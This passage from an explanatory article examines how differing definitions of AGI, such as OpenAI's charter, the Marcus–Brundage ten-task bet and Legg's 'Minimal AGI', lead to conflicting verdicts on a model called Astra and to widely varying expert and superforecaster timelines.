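| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer, with partial credit) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

These scores are much lower than 99.9%, but OpenAI gives no human scores on the same tasks, only those of other AI models, so 41.4% on AutomationBench could be above or below what a typical office worker would manage. The scores do suggest that an employer who gave Astra such work would often get it back unfinished or wrong. That counts against the claim that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Todd interprets as requiring that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job.

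Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure that combines several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Claude Fable 5.1 would also have passed any AGI threshold on that index low enough for Astra to pass.

Verdicts also depend on which AI is being judged. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. On September 10, the AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The society also warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. Like "the best human", "the best AI" is ambiguous, because it can mean one model or a different model for each task.

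### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They describe four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient humans, which matches the order of their list:

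| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

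Only six of the tasks are set at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so an AI also has to do at least two at the limit of human ability. Converting proofs looks the most attainable of these, since OpenAI says that Astra has already formalized the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. But the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. Even after that, the AI would need to write a book or screenplay, or make a discovery, of the highest standard, with little or no human involvement.

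Roytburg uses the list to illustrate what a well-educated adult can do, the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues. But very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and probably nobody alive could do eight of the ten tasks. The consultancy Forrester describes the list better in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, objecting that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It adds that Marcus helped develop the well-educated-adult definition before he turned to the harder list.

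The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reports that when OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. This doesn't mean that AI has failed them. A panel of judges will decide the bet, which allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of preparation for each task, and developers may have had no reason to spend that much.

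### Verdicts on one model

Here is how Astra fares against a range of targets, starting with those it meets:

| Target | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality, as Agüera y Arcas uses the term AGI | Met | In his view, the models of 2023 already met it |
| Forrester's "competent" stage of AGI | Met, barely | Forrester's own assessment |
| Typical people at ARC-AGI-3 | Met with the adapter, missed in the standard harness | 99.9% and 62.7% |
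| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably missed | Weak office results and no physical work |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Missed, by implication | Legg still treated it as uncertain in November 2026 |
| Superintelligence | Missed | Even typical people matched or beat it on 4% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| Well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | The project page listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026 |
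| Median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Not tested | No human scores for the office tests |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not judged | The bet runs to the end of 2027 |
| A $1 billion company (Huang, March 2026) | Not tested | Nobody has reported an attempt |
| Deriving relativity from the knowledge of 1911 (Hassabis) | Can't take the test | Its training data came from after 1911 |

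Astra clearly meets only undemanding or narrow targets, but there are few others that it has definitely missed. Most of the harder targets require a comparison with people that nobody has run. People who said confidently in September 2026 that Astra was or was not AGI therefore went beyond the evidence, unless they had a low target in mind.

Forrester wrote down its criteria in August 2025, a year before it applied them to Astra. But its "competent" stage requires a system to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, far less than "Competent" requires in the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues. A company that planned its staffing around one meaning when its supplier meant the other would badly misjudge what the system could do.

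Some people would reject Astra whatever it scored. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the whole internet, and should learn better than people from far less reading. His target is about how a system learns, so a list of tasks it can already do wouldn't show whether the system meets it.

### Every task and every job

Forecasts are also sensitive to wording. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario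 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes the survey as still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026.

The 69-year gap is very hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do all of a baker's tasks better and more cheaply than the baker, including ordering flour and deciding what to bake, they could do the baker's job. Combining these tasks may be difficult, but it is also a task. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than machines that can do every task.

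Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. The way AI Impacts asked the questions is a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers estimated dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought hard cases to mind. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. So the questions differed in more than their definitions, even within one survey.

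Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and asked others for the event's probability by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects like this can shift the forecast date for a single definition by 10 to 15 years.

In the 2022 survey, the 50% dates were later, at 2060 for every task and 2164 for full automation of labor. The 2023 dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, but the waiting times shrank by almost the same proportion, slightly more than a third. The wait fell from 38 years to 24 for every task and from 142 to 93 for full automation. Researchers seem to have become more optimistic about AI in general without changing their view of how the two milestones compare. Part of the change may come from who answered, since AI Impacts invited authors from a wider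 range of venues in 2023.

### Putting the targets in order

One target is at least as hard as another if any system that met it would also have to meet the other. A consistent forecaster can't then give the harder one an earlier date. Some of the targets in Sarma and colleagues' review fall into a rough order, from easiest to hardest:

1. The conditions that forecasting platforms use to settle bets about AGI, which have to be concrete and therefore tend to be narrow
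2. Doing most human professions at least as well as a typical human
3. Matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks
4. Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if that includes the best workers

In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many common definitions. Its median is about 14 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, but the Metaculus forecasts also came from different people, more than two years later.

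The review, which language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, shows how easily the levels get mixed up. It uses "high-level machine intelligence" for both the second and the fourth target on this list. A reader could conclude that the surveyed researchers did not expect AI to match typical workers at most professions until 2047, although the survey had asked about every task.

Some targets don't fit into the order. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is an "Automated Coder". According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet this target while being useless at law, or could be a good lawyer and accountant without meeting it.

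Forecasts can also be about AI's effects rather than its abilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Financial markets mostly provide evidence on the economist's question. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that an extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real interest rates by about one point, so investors who expected AI to cause explosive growth would push rates up sharply. Rates barely moved when Astra was released, which is some evidence that investors don't expect such growth soon, but Brockman could still be right about Astra's abilities.

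### The level or the people

When two forecasts come from different people, their dates may differ because of the definitions used, the forecasters chosen, or both. A survey that asks the same groups several questions can separate the two effects. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

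| Group | AI has an 80% success rate on software tasks that take experts 8 hours | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |

The median date differs by two or three years between groups and by about 20 years between targets. The gap between groups can be larger, though, since the median member of the public gave 2037 for the software tasks.

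The dates for beating professionals assume that this happens during the century, and the median superforecaster gave that an 80% chance. Someone who holds both median views therefore gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2047, and would reach 50% some years later. In the AI Impacts survey, 2047 is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, so the matching dates are not evidence that the two groups agree.

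The software forecasts already look too low. The experts predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview has already reached about 4 hours, and at the recent pace the time horizon would double to 8 hours in well under a year. The forecast date for beating professionals isn't necessarily too late, because progress on software tasks has been unusually fast.

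Comparing one person's forecasts over time also helps because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes, an average can move just because different people are contributing to it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so a new set of forecasters can't explain those changes. A tracker by FutureSearch compares several such people under a single definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans. FutureSearch acknowledges that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, so some of the disagreement the tracker shows may still be about the target.

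Legg expected full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI would cover the entire range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

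Legg's date for Minimal AGI is more than 20 years earlier than the experts' 2050. Most of that gap seems to come from a disagreement about how long AI will take to go from ordinary to exceptional ability, rather than from his easier target. His full AGI is at least as demanding as the experts' target, or very nearly, because a system with the whole range of human cognition should match top professionals in non-physical work. If Minimal AGI arrives around 2028, his estimate puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, still 16 to 19 years before 2050. Legg works at a leading developer, which may mean he knows more than the panel about what is coming, or may make him too optimistic.
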